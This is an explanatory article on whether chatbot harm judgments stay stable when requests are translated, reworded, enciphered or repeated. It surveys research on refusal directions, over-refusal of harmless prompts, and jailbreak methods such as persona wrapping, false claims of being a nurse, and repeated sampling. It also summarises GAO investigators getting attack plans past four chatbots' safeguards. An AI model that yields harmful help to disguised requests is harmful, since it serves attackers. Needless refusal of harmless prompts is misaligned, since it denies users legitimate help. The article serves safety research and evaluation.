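# Which input transformations should leave a model's harm judgments unchanged

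## Harm judgments, refusals and what invariance means

A chat assistant is a large language model, a program that continues text, that has been further trained on conversations. Developers train these assistants to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. A *refusal* is a response that declines the request. *Unsafe compliance* is a response that gives usable help with a harmful request, and *over-refusal* is the refusal of a harmless one.

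A user can type a request plainly in English, translate it, place it inside a long document or send it as a picture. The plain, direct wording is the *canonical prompt*, and a *transformation* is a rule that turns one input into another, such as by translating it or adding text around it. Many transformations change whether the model answers without changing what a person could do with the answer. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful requests to Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, both as chat messages and in the layout of a software agent, which adds a role description, instructions and a machine-readable list of tools. The model refused 58% of the requests in chat and 3% in the agent layout. If anything, it should have refused more often in the agent layout, because an agent can act on a request as well as talk about it.

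The *invariance requirement* is that a model judge a transformed input the same way it judges the original. Judgments should be distinguished from refusals, which are what most experiments record.

### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, including a good deal about crime, injury and blame. Post-training then adjusts the network, using example conversations and ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions but refuses some of them. The network already carries information about harm before post-training teaches it to refuse.

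*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked how representations of moral content and refusal developed in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer publishes saved copies from successive stages of training. The representation of moral content formed during pretraining; post-training rotated it once and did not change it further. The representation that drives refusal existed only in a faint early form before post-training, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to the final version (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation).

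A model's *harm judgment* is its assessment of whether fulfilling a request would do harm, as distinct from its response. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that take images as well as text, names four combinations of judgment and response. A model that recognises the harm may decline (genuine refusal) or help anyway (informed compliance). A model that misses the harm may still decline (blind refusal) or answer the innocent surface meaning of the request (deflection). A count of refusals does not distinguish blind refusals from genuine ones, but a blind refusal seems unlikely to survive a change of wording, since something in the wording presumably triggered it.

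These labels are based on the model's answer, so they identify only harm that the model mentions. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) likewise separates harmful help that acknowledges the harm from harmful help that does not, and it does not use the label to infer what the model recognised internally. Researchers have to examine the model's internals to determine that.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the network

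While a network processes text, it holds a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers treat each list as a point in space and look for directions in that space that are associated with particular behaviours. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took the difference between the average points for harmful and harmless instructions. In each of 13 open chat models, they found a single direction of this kind that refusal depended on. Erasing it stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones; one Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

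*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that this direction mostly does not represent harm. The paper compares the model's internal representations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the entire input, which comes after the formatting markers that a chat program adds. At the end of the instruction, the representations grouped by harm, with harmful requests that the model had accepted close to harmful requests that it had refused. At the end of the entire input, they grouped by whether the model had accepted or refused the request, so accepted harmful requests were among the accepted harmless ones.

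Grouping alone proves little. The online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another possible explanation, that the model simply misjudges some requests and the points group by harm in both places. To test this, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no, so the cooperative-sounding word meant "harmful". Pushing the activations (the lists of numbers) for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The conference slides by Zhao and colleagues add that, for a plainly dangerous request, the refusal push changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", so it brings out refusal-sounding words regardless of their meaning.

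Those experiments used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, all released before 2025. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found distinct harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, but the separation depends on depth. In Llama 3.1-8B, the directions nearly coincide around the twelfth layer and are only weakly related in the late layers. Wrapping a request in a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place, automated rewriting lowered the harm signal, and disguising the request as code lowered both. A transformation can therefore change the harm judgment itself or keep that judgment from triggering a refusal. In the persona and rewriting cases, the harm signal was strong again while the model wrote the harmful answer, but this was too late to stop it.

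Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities, and found that the cosine similarities between them were typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet the directions acted much like a single control, because adding any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. This suggests that a model that refuses more does not necessarily judge harm better.

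Models seem to differ in how much of their moral information feeds into refusal. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal drew on a narrow harm signal, and that erasing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero while the moral-judgment score barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). Refusal in Llama 3.1 appeared to draw on broader moral content. The full causal test covered only OLMo-3, and all of this internal evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

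The gap can also be seen from behaviour alone. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screens. When the researchers asked about the same pages, the models flagged most of the harms that they went on to carry out. Some of those flags were weak evidence that the models recognised harm, because without step-by-step reasoning they also said "stop" on 38–44% of harmless twin tasks, compared with 62–73% of the harmful ones. At the moment of confirming an action, agents answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the fact that revealed the harm was on the record in front of them, but in 2–14% when they had read it in an email screens earlier.

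### Three forms of the requirement

Let *x* be an input, *T* a transformation and *T(x)* the transformed input. Let *R(x)* be 1 if the model refuses *x* and 0 if it does not. *R* is a proxy for the harm judgment, used because testers can observe refusals. *R* can change even when the judgment has not, for example if a persona suppresses the refusal but leaves the harm signal intact.

The **strict** form is

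R(T(x)) = R(x).

Whatever the model refused it still refuses, and whatever it answered it still answers.

The **one-sided** form is

if R(x) = 1, then R(T(x)) = 1.

The one-sided form of invariance requires only that a refused request still be refused after it is transformed. If a model wrongly answers a harmful request in English but refuses it in French, it violates the strict form. It still satisfies the one-sided form, because translating the request into French did not make the response more harmful. Someone worried only about misuse will prefer the one-sided form.

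The **probabilistic** form is

|Pr[R(T(x)) = 1] − Pr[R(x) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer the identical prompt on the next. This form of invariance lets the chance of refusal change by at most ε, say 0.02. The bound has to hold for each prompt, because large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

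Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a transformed prompt as it responds to the plain one. The goal is something like the strict form of invariance. A certificate is a proof or statistical bound showing that no change within a stated set, or at most a stated share of those changes, alters the decision.

A model can satisfy all of these forms without judging harm correctly, for example by refusing every request or by answering every request. The requirement for harmful requests therefore needs a matching one for harmless requests: if *x* is harmless and R(x) = 0, then R(T(x)) = 0. It also needs a check that the model handles the canonical prompts correctly.

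### One hundred prompts

Suppose a tester puts 100 harmful prompts to a model, each in its canonical form and in a transformed form, and gets these counts.

| | Refusal, transformed form | No refusal, transformed form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, original form | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| No refusal, original form | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The refusal rate falls from 94% to 92%, but six outcomes flip, so the two rates alone understate the transformation's effect. If refusals indicate harm judgments, six judgments flip too. The strict form of invariance fails on six prompts and the one-sided form on four. The attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that get unsafe compliance under a given transformation, is at most 8%, and reaches 8% only if every answer other than a refusal gives usable help.

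Nobody can tell from the totals that there were six flips. Refusal rates of 94% and 92% on 100 prompts are compatible with any even number of flips from 2 to 14. There are two if every change goes the same way, and 14 if the transformation makes the model refuse all six prompts it originally answered and answer eight it originally refused. Only a *paired test*, which compares the model's behaviour on each input with its behaviour on the transformed version, can tell these cases apart.

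Pairing also guards against over-reading the results. Losing four refusals and gaining two is weak evidence that the transformation makes the model more permissive, because six coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 69% of the time. Six flips also may not exceed the noise floor, which is how often the outcome changes when the identical input is run again.

Models that refuse harmless requests at the same rate can still differ a great deal internally. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built about 10,000 harmless prompts that sound risky, arranged in clusters of paraphrases. Mistral 7B refused 4.65% of them and Qwen 3 8B refused 4.66%. For each refusal, the researchers took the most similar prompts that the model had accepted and scored how far its word-by-word processing of the refused prompt diverged from its processing of the accepted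 ones. About 41% of Mistral's refusals exceeded their threshold for a severe contradiction, against 0.4% of Qwen's. The average scores are much closer (0.74 and 0.67), so part of that gap depends on where the threshold was set.

### Testing without an answer key

Paired tests are a form of *metamorphic testing*, an older idea from software engineering that checks a relation between outputs when no correct answer is available. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, considered programs whose answers are hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest route through a large network. If the links run both ways, the shortest distance from *a* to *c* must equal the shortest distance from *c* to *a*. A tester can run the program in both directions and, if the lengths differ, conclude that there is a bug without knowing the true distance.

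Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, state the general pattern that if a certain relation holds between the inputs, a certain relation must hold between the outputs. For refusals, if T(x) asks for the same thing as x, then R(T(x)) = R(x). They collected 191 such relations from earlier papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 in some 560,000 tests of ordinary language tasks. The models broke the expected relation 18% of the time on average, but only about 60% of the 937 violations the researchers checked by hand were real faults. de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, include an identity transformation, which returns the problem unchanged, to measure how much a model's output varies on its own.

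Some transformations should change a model's output. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) distinguish invariance tests, where the output should stay the same, from directional expectation tests, where it should move in a known direction or at least not in the opposite one. Their examples come from software that rates how positive or negative a text is. Swapping one city for another in a tweet to an airline should not change the rating, and adding an insult should not make it more positive. One commercial service failed about 21% of the tests that swapped locations and 35% of those that added negative phrases.

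Harm judgments need both invariance tests and tests of whether the judgment changes when it should. Translating a harmful request should not change a model's refusal, but replacing the harmful aim with a harmless one should remove it. Pan and colleagues built 400 pairs that can test the second case, each consisting of a harmful request and a minimal rewrite that makes it benign but keeps the scenario and the tools. A model that refuses everything passes the invariance tests but fails these.

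Any invariance test assumes that the transformed prompt still asks for the same thing, and this assumption is its weak point. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) checked the one-sided form on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using 97 harmful prompts and 1,836 automatic rewordings. Both models refused more than 95% of the originals. Automatic graders flagged 312 cases in which a refusal had turned into compliance, and human reviewers confirmed 19. In 159 of the 312, the rewording had changed the intent, and in most of the others that the reviewers assessed, the model had not really complied. Yet 89% of a sample of 150 rewordings from the whole set had kept the intent. Rewordings that change the intent are concentrated among the apparent failures because a model should answer a request that has become harmless.

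## When a change of form should leave the judgment alone

Whether a transformed prompt still asks for "the same thing" is really three questions, which can have different answers:

1. Can a reader still recover the same request from the new form?
2. Would the answer help the recipient as much?
3. Does the new form give the same evidence about who is asking and why?

If all three answers are yes, the harm judgment should stay the same. If any answer is no, there may be good reason to change it.

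A request translated from English into French, for example, should get the same judgment as the original. A competent reader would understand the same request, and the answer would be just as useful, because free tools can translate it into English. The choice of language hints at where the writer lives but reveals almost nothing about why they want the answer. This requirement doesn't apply when the translation is so poor that the request is lost.

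Enciphered messages are a harder case. A model that cannot decipher a request cannot help with it. If it can, its answer is as useful as it would be if the request were in plain text, but the cipher is weak evidence that the sender is hiding something. Few people encipher an ordinary question, though some do for a puzzle or a class, or because their software encodes text in transit. The cipher might therefore justify a little more caution, and it gives no reason for less.

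Adding "I am a nurse" to a plain question about drug doses changes the evidence about the sender, but not the request or the text of the answer. Strict invariance looks wrong here, since a real nurse has good reason to want details that a model might withhold from a stranger, but anyone can claim to be a nurse.

### What the judgment should depend on

The simplest position is that a model should judge a request only by its meaning. Harm comes from what a person can do with the help, and that does not change when the request is written in Welsh or in capital letters. If a model were more lenient with requests in a certain form, people with bad aims would use that form. It would also be unfair for Yoruba speakers to get more refusals or more dangerous advice than English speakers.

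It is hard to say what counts as part of a request's meaning. OpenAI (2025) gives two examples in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. One user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, and the model should calculate it. Another asks for help building the bomb and wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives, and the model should refuse. Both requests need the same school formula, which anyone can look up. OpenAI says the model should refuse because helping someone who has announced an illicit aim would implicitly endorse it. Someone who thinks harm judgments should depend only on meaning can accept this, because the second user stated the aim. But the nurse's stated profession is then part of the meaning too, so this position no longer settles the nurse's case.

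Others would apply a one-sided version of the requirement, in which form counts as evidence of intent only when it makes the model more cautious. A cipher may make the model more cautious, but a job title must not make it less so. They argue that users choose the form, and someone with a harmful aim will try wordings until one works. Any wording that makes the model less cautious therefore attracts such people, while none of them will seek out a wording that makes refusal more likely.

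Anthropic partly takes this approach in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models. It asks Claude to scrutinise instructions that would unlock a behaviour more than instructions to be more careful. But it doesn't impose a strict one-way rule, because it also lets Claude say more when there is good evidence that the user is, for example, a doctor. Under a strict one-way rule, the doctor would get only what an anonymous stranger gets.

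*Claude's Constitution* also takes a different view, treating the judgment as a policy. Claude usually cannot verify who is writing, so Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might send the message in that setting and choosing the response that works best across all of them. Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because the potential harm is so great, but it can answer others even if most senders intend harm, because the answer can do little damage. On this view, a transformation matters if it changes who is likely to be sending the message.

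Suppose 1,000 people ask the nurse's question about doses and 10 of them mean harm. If 30% of each group say they are nurses, then 1% of the self-described nurses mean harm, the same share as among everyone who asks, so the claim is no evidence of intent either way. Then word spreads that the claim unlocks an answer, and all 10 start making it. The self-described nurses now include 297 harmless askers and 10 dangerous ones, so the dangerous share is about 3.3%. Because the model rewarded the claim, it has become weak evidence of harmful intent. A claim that is hard to fake, such as a login that a hospital has checked, would keep more of its value as evidence.

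Under the policy view, a model has to estimate who is sending a request, although it cannot see these people and they react to its decisions. For the gravest requests the estimate hardly matters, because no realistic mix of senders would make the risk acceptable. Invariance should therefore be close to absolute for help with mass-casualty weapons, and it can be looser where the worst outcome is minor.

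*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a training method that judges the model's answer instead of the user's request. Earlier training taught models to either answer a request fully or refuse it, which works badly when an engineer and an arsonist would type the same question. The newer method rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. In OpenAI's comparisons, it made models safer on such dual-use questions and more helpful overall, and the remaining failures were less severe. The method helps with invariance because the model usually answers in ordinary language even when the request is disguised, so a judge can read the answer without having to decode the request. This fails if the user gets the model to disguise the answer too, or spreads a harmful project over many answers that each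 look harmless.

### Translating text that the user supplies

Sometimes the user asks for the transformation itself, such as a German translation of a pasted text. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to carry out limited requests of this kind even if they would have refused to write the text themselves. The list covers translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and correcting grammar. In one example, the model should give the German for a traveller's question about whether cannabis is legal and where to get it. In another, it should extract names, class years and phone numbers from an alumni directory.

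The exception covers only text that the user supplies directly, so a title or a link is not enough. The model may not add forbidden material, fill in missing parts or correct instructions meant for a harmful activity. Nor may it perform a forbidden action just because someone calls it a translation. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary of the February 2025 edition, lists one category of content that the model may not transform even when the user supplies it: sexual content involving minors.

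OpenAI's reason is that a user who already has the text gains little from a new version of it, and that many simpler tools can translate or check spelling. This is persuasive when the user can read the text. If the user has instructions in a language they don't know, the translation provides most of the help, so the argument depends entirely on other tools being available. The argument is weakest for summaries, because condensing many documents into a usable page takes more skill than checking spelling.

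OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, including on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values as well as the specific instructions they receive. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new edition has a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's reading of what people intend. This gives evidence about the sender a larger role in the Spec. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the new edition similar to an older one in philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged. The rule on supplied text has therefore probably survived in some form, though its wording may have changed.

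### What changed in the government's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to get attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four at first refused or otherwise blocked the investigators, but later gave them what they wanted. The investigators changed their messages but kept the same goal, so the tests are directly relevant to evidence about the sender.

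GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that two platforms produced information for a mass-casualty bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. The prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, content removal and account suspensions, but the investigators got past them with what GAO calls common techniques. They then checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

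According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), the investigators opened individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from a federal standards agency, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four platforms. They then succeeded by improvising follow-ups to each system's answers.

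So the answered requests, unlike the refused ones, were improvised and came later in an exchange. GAO withheld the techniques, for good reason, so at least three explanations remain possible. The investigators may have added a false purpose, in which case the models' answers depended on false evidence about the sender. They may have asked for smaller pieces, which would have changed the request itself. Or they may have kept asking until a model answered. A one-way rule about form would have helped in the first case but done little in the other two.

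Even so, the models' behavior is harder to defend if the follow-ups came in the same conversation as the refused prompts, as replies to a system's answers normally would. The model would then have already seen the user ask for something plainly harmful, and a milder question from that user deserves more caution than the same question from a stranger. A model that judges each message separately ignores its best evidence of the user's intent.

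The tests also show the limits of judging each answer on its own. According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. Brinsa takes this to mean that nearly every answer can pass while the conversation as a whole fails. That may be right, but the three bad responses might equally have contained the parts that mattered. GAO adds that the information was not new, but that the platforms turned it into viable plans in hours, when the work might otherwise have taken weeks or months. The platforms helped by assembling the information, and OpenAI's argument about supplied text is also weakest for that kind of help.

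These results don't measure how often safeguards fail. Investigators tested each platform only once and did not disclose which platform produced which result, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They reported no reruns of identical prompts to show how much responses vary by chance. The four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

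### Ignoring a change that matters

A model can also keep the same judgment when it should change it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied this in image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Researchers had worried about excessive sensitivity, where a tiny change to a picture alters the classifier's label although a person sees the same object, so they had trained classifiers to ignore all changes below a certain size. Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes that do alter what a person sees, such as turning one handwritten digit into another, and found that classifiers trained this way kept the old label. Some of these classifiers came with a correct proof that no change of that size could alter their label, which guaranteed a wrong answer for those pictures.

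The error came from measuring sameness by how much the picture changed. Counting changed words would fail in the same way for harm judgments. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a routine question about stopping a program, but replacing the last two words with "person" makes it a question about murder. A translation can change every word without changing the request.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* around such contrasts. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones through double meanings, figures of speech or fictional settings, and 200 unsafe counterparts. A model that reacts to the word "kill" treats the safe and unsafe prompts alike, so it gets one group wrong. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open model, refused more than a third of the safe prompts outright. Newer models do much better on that set, but the problem returns whenever someone generates transformations automatically.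 If a developer trained a model to refuse every rewording that Moshood and colleagues' graders flagged, about half of those examples would teach it to ignore a change of intent.

Small edits can also add up to a change in whether a prompt is harmful. Suppose each of ten edits seems too slight to matter, and a developer requires the same judgment before and after each one. If the first prompt is harmful and the last is harmless, the model must judge both the same way and will be wrong about one of them.

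### When every rewriting counts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, prove what follows when the demand for invariance has no limit at all. They consider a judge that sees a model's output and must decide whether to let the user have it. Let *S* be the set of all texts up to some fixed length and *P* the set of texts that the judge permits. A rewriting *g* is invertible if nobody who knows the rule can fail to get the original back. The requirement is:

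if x is not in P, and the user can undo g, then g(x) is not in P.

This seems reasonable, since an encrypted recipe is as dangerous as a plain one in the hands of someone who has the key. Glukhov and colleagues then assume that the model can apply any rewriting the user describes, and that the judge has no information about which rewritings the user can undo. It follows that *P* is either empty or the whole of *S*, so the judge must either forbid everything or permit everything.

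The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the judge forbids some text *y* and permits some text *z*. There is an invertible rewriting that swaps *y* with *z* and leaves every other text alone. The user may know that rewriting, so *z* may be *y* in disguise, and the judge has to forbid *z* after all. (The published proof swaps two equal-sized sets of texts, but a single pair is enough.)

Suppose a model has only four possible outputs: north, south, east and west. A person in hiding has gone west, so the judge forbids "west". But a user can ask the model to swap east and west in its answers. "East" would then reveal where the person went, so the judge must forbid it too. Other users could swap west with north or south, so the judge would have to forbid all four outputs. The only other consistent policy is to permit all four, including "west".

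The theorem is stricter than practice requires. A user can easily remember a swap of two compass points, but turning a page of dangerous instructions into one particular weather report would usually require a key about as long as the instructions, and a user with that key would hardly need the model. The serious threat comes from short rules, such as ciphers, that work on any text. Their output mostly looks like gibberish, so a judge could refuse to pass gibberish, though this would inconvenience people with honest uses for encoded text.

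Glukhov and colleagues state that the theorem applies only to outputs. For inputs they rely on Rice's theorem, an older result in computability, which implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether it will behave in a given way. A prompt can contain a program, so in general a judge may have to run the model to learn what the prompt leads to. They concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory and bounded inputs, although predicting what a program will do remains hard in practice.

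An obvious repair is to demand invariance only under rewritings that the model can read. This can work formally. If the only rewriting that counts is the swap of east and west, the judge forbids both and still permits north and south. More generally, two texts belong to the same group if one or more accepted rewritings turn one into the other. The judgment must be the same within each group but can differ between groups. The theorem describes the case in which all texts fall into one group.

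Whether the repair works depends on what "can read" means. If it means the languages and common ciphers that a model recognises unaided, the groups stay separate except for coincidences among short texts. Moving each letter of "cheer" seven places along the alphabet gives "jolly", for example, but such a coincidence is extremely unlikely over a page. If it means anything the model could read once somebody explained the rule, then a capable model can read nearly every rewriting a user could describe, especially if it can also run code, so the groups merge and the theorem applies again.

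The judge can still avoid a contradiction by looking at the conversation as well as the output. It can treat "East" as forbidden after a user has arranged the swap and harmless otherwise, because the conversation shows which rewriting is in use. A model that applies a rewriting must have access to the rule, so it is better placed to judge than a separate filter that reads only the finished text. If the model drafts its answer in plain words before encoding it, a judge can read the draft. Otherwise, the judge has to decode the output with the rule from the conversation, or look for the harm signal in the model's activations.

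## The same request asked again or reworded

The smallest possible transformation is to send exactly the same text again. The value of an answer and the evidence about the sender haven't changed, so a model should respond the same way. Models don't always do so, and any effect measured in a test of rewording has to be larger than the variation seen when the same text is repeated.

### Why identical requests get different responses

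At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how randomly it chooses among them. Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, the same prompt can produce different answers. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, which can also change the rest of the answer.

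In an ICML workshop paper, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) measured how often batch size changes whether a model refuses. Three small open models answered the same prompts at temperature 0 in batches of different sizes. Automatic labels changed in 0.51% of cases on safety prompts and 0.14% on ordinary test questions. A hand review of 63 apparent changes found only 17 real ones, so refusals were less fragile than the automatic labels suggested. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer had missed. The corrected rate is about 0.16%.

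Refusals also no longer appeared fragile in a larger comparison of 15 models, where safety labels changed about as often as ordinary labels. Between 0% and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model, and changes towards refusal were twice as common as changes towards compliance.

Kadadekar separately tested whether the other requests in a batch affect the result. Kadadekar found no overall effect, but the test could not have detected a shift smaller than about 4.7 percentage points, and logs confirmed that the requests had run together in only 22% of cases. Of the 31 flips, 28 went in the unsafe direction. That is too small a sample to settle much, but the pattern is worth watching. Batch noise also seems removable. On 55 prompts that had looked sensitive to batching, standard server software reproduced 22 flips, and a version that keeps the arithmetic the same for every batch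 size produced none.

Other reruns have varied much more. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four open models of moderate size, five times at each of four temperatures. Another language model, the judge, labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Across the five runs, between 5% and 12% of prompts got more than one label at temperature 0, and between 13% and 24% did at temperature 1.

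Part of this noise comes from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the prompts, but the judge still labelled 9 of those sets inconsistently. The three-way labels also add noise. Across all temperatures, 25% of prompts changed label at least once, but only 11% did if partial help counted as refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unstable prompts were mostly ones where it is unclear what counts as harm. Larsen classed 89% of the copyright requests as unstable and none of the 15 about self-harm. A noise floor therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompts, labels and judge it was measured on.

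### Asking a hundred times

Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of unsafe compliance each time it receives a certain request, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one unsafe answer in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If a model refuses the request 99 times out of 100 (p = 0.01) and a user asks 100 times (K = 100), the chance that it complies at least once is about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent.

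The formula applies to one request at a time, so a benchmark average can't simply replace *p*. A model might give unsafe answers to 1% of harmful prompts when a tester asks each one once. If every prompt has a 1% chance of failure, about 63% of them will fail at least once in 100 tries. If instead 1% of the prompts always fail and the rest never do, asking again won't make any more of them fail. The first model is far easier to misuse, but testers can't distinguish it from the second by running each prompt once.

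Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023. It gave no unsafe answers when they asked each request once. When they asked each one 100 times in the same words, at a common default temperature of 0.8, 50% of the requests got at least one unsafe answer, as scored by a strict automatic judge. An informal reading by hand gave a figure of about 42%. A cruder check, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave 100%, partly because some answers were incoherent. An elaborate rewording that reportedly succeeds on half of all requests after 100 attempts should therefore be compared with 100 attempts using the plain wording.

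Testers need more runs to catch rarer failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), estimated failure rates were close to zero with very few runs per prompt and rose with more. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that the estimates stabilize after roughly 20 to 50 runs. That is enough to catch common failures, but 50 runs will miss a failure with a 1% chance per run about 60% of the time. Even after 100 refusals in a row, the failure rate could still be nearly 3%.

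### Five forms of 370 requests

The most careful test of rewording is by Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They took 370 harmful requests from two public test sets, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violence, and put each one into five forms:

- the original English
- a paraphrase, made by translating the request into a distant language and back
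- a Chinese translation
- a mixture of English and Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question

They prepared all the texts in advance, so every model received the same wording and none had to do the rewriting. Five models answered at temperature 0. A Claude model judged whether each answer refused and whether it gave usable help with the original request. A person labelled 185 of the answers without seeing the Claude model's verdicts, and the two agreed closely on unsafe compliance (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

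The table gives results in percent. The first four columns of figures cover harmful requests. The last column gives the share of the 250 safe XSTest prompts that a model answered in their original form but refused in at least one other form.

| Model | Unsafe, original form | Unsafe, worst single form | Unsafe in any of the five | Newly unsafe when reworded | Harmless, newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
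| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

No single form of the request was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared each of the four rewordings with the original for each of the five models, and only six of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Five of the six were decreases in unsafe compliance, and the other was an increase for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese. The tests had little power to detect small effects, so some of the other 14 comparisons may also involve real differences.

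A user with a harmful aim can try all five forms of a request and needs only one to work, so it matters how many requests get an unsafe answer in at least one form (the union). With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe answer in some other form. Every rewording still lowered the model's overall rate of unsafe compliance, in one case from 14.9% to 6.5%, because it fixed more failures than it introduced. A tester who looked only at these averages would conclude that rewording makes the model safer.

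A union can also grow by chance, since it gives the model five opportunities to fail. To check this, Zhou and colleagues ran the original wording five times on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The wording of the answers often changed, but none of the 370 requests became newly unsafe, so the true rate of newly unsafe requests from repetition alone is probably below 1% for those models. Their newly unsafe shares of 9.2% and 6.2% in the union are therefore hard to attribute to chance.

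The evidence is weaker for the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest effect and no measured noise floor. Zhou and colleagues argue that with five independent draws at the observed rates, 26% to 58% of requests would have failed at least once, well above the 12% to 28% they found. This shows that the same requests tend to fail in several forms, but it doesn't rule out noise, because reruns of an identical prompt would also tend to fail on the same requests. Given how much Larsen's models varied at temperature 0, some of Gemini's 13% could be noise.

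Changes of intent are less of a concern here than they were for Moshood and colleagues. The judge compared each answer with the original request, so a harmless answer to a softened question should not count as unsafe. Excluding the rewordings that lost the original intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's union only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

Rewording also made the models refuse 6% to 18% of the harmless prompts they had answered before (last column of the table), which suggests that the problem isn't specific to harmful requests. For two models, these new refusals were more common than new unsafe compliance, though the two sets of prompts cover different topics, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. A developer who responded by making the model refuse more would probably reduce new unsafe compliance but increase new refusals of harmless prompts.

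All five models dated from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages describe an earlier generation. Newer models seem steadier, since Moshood and colleagues confirmed few failures on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though they used a different method.

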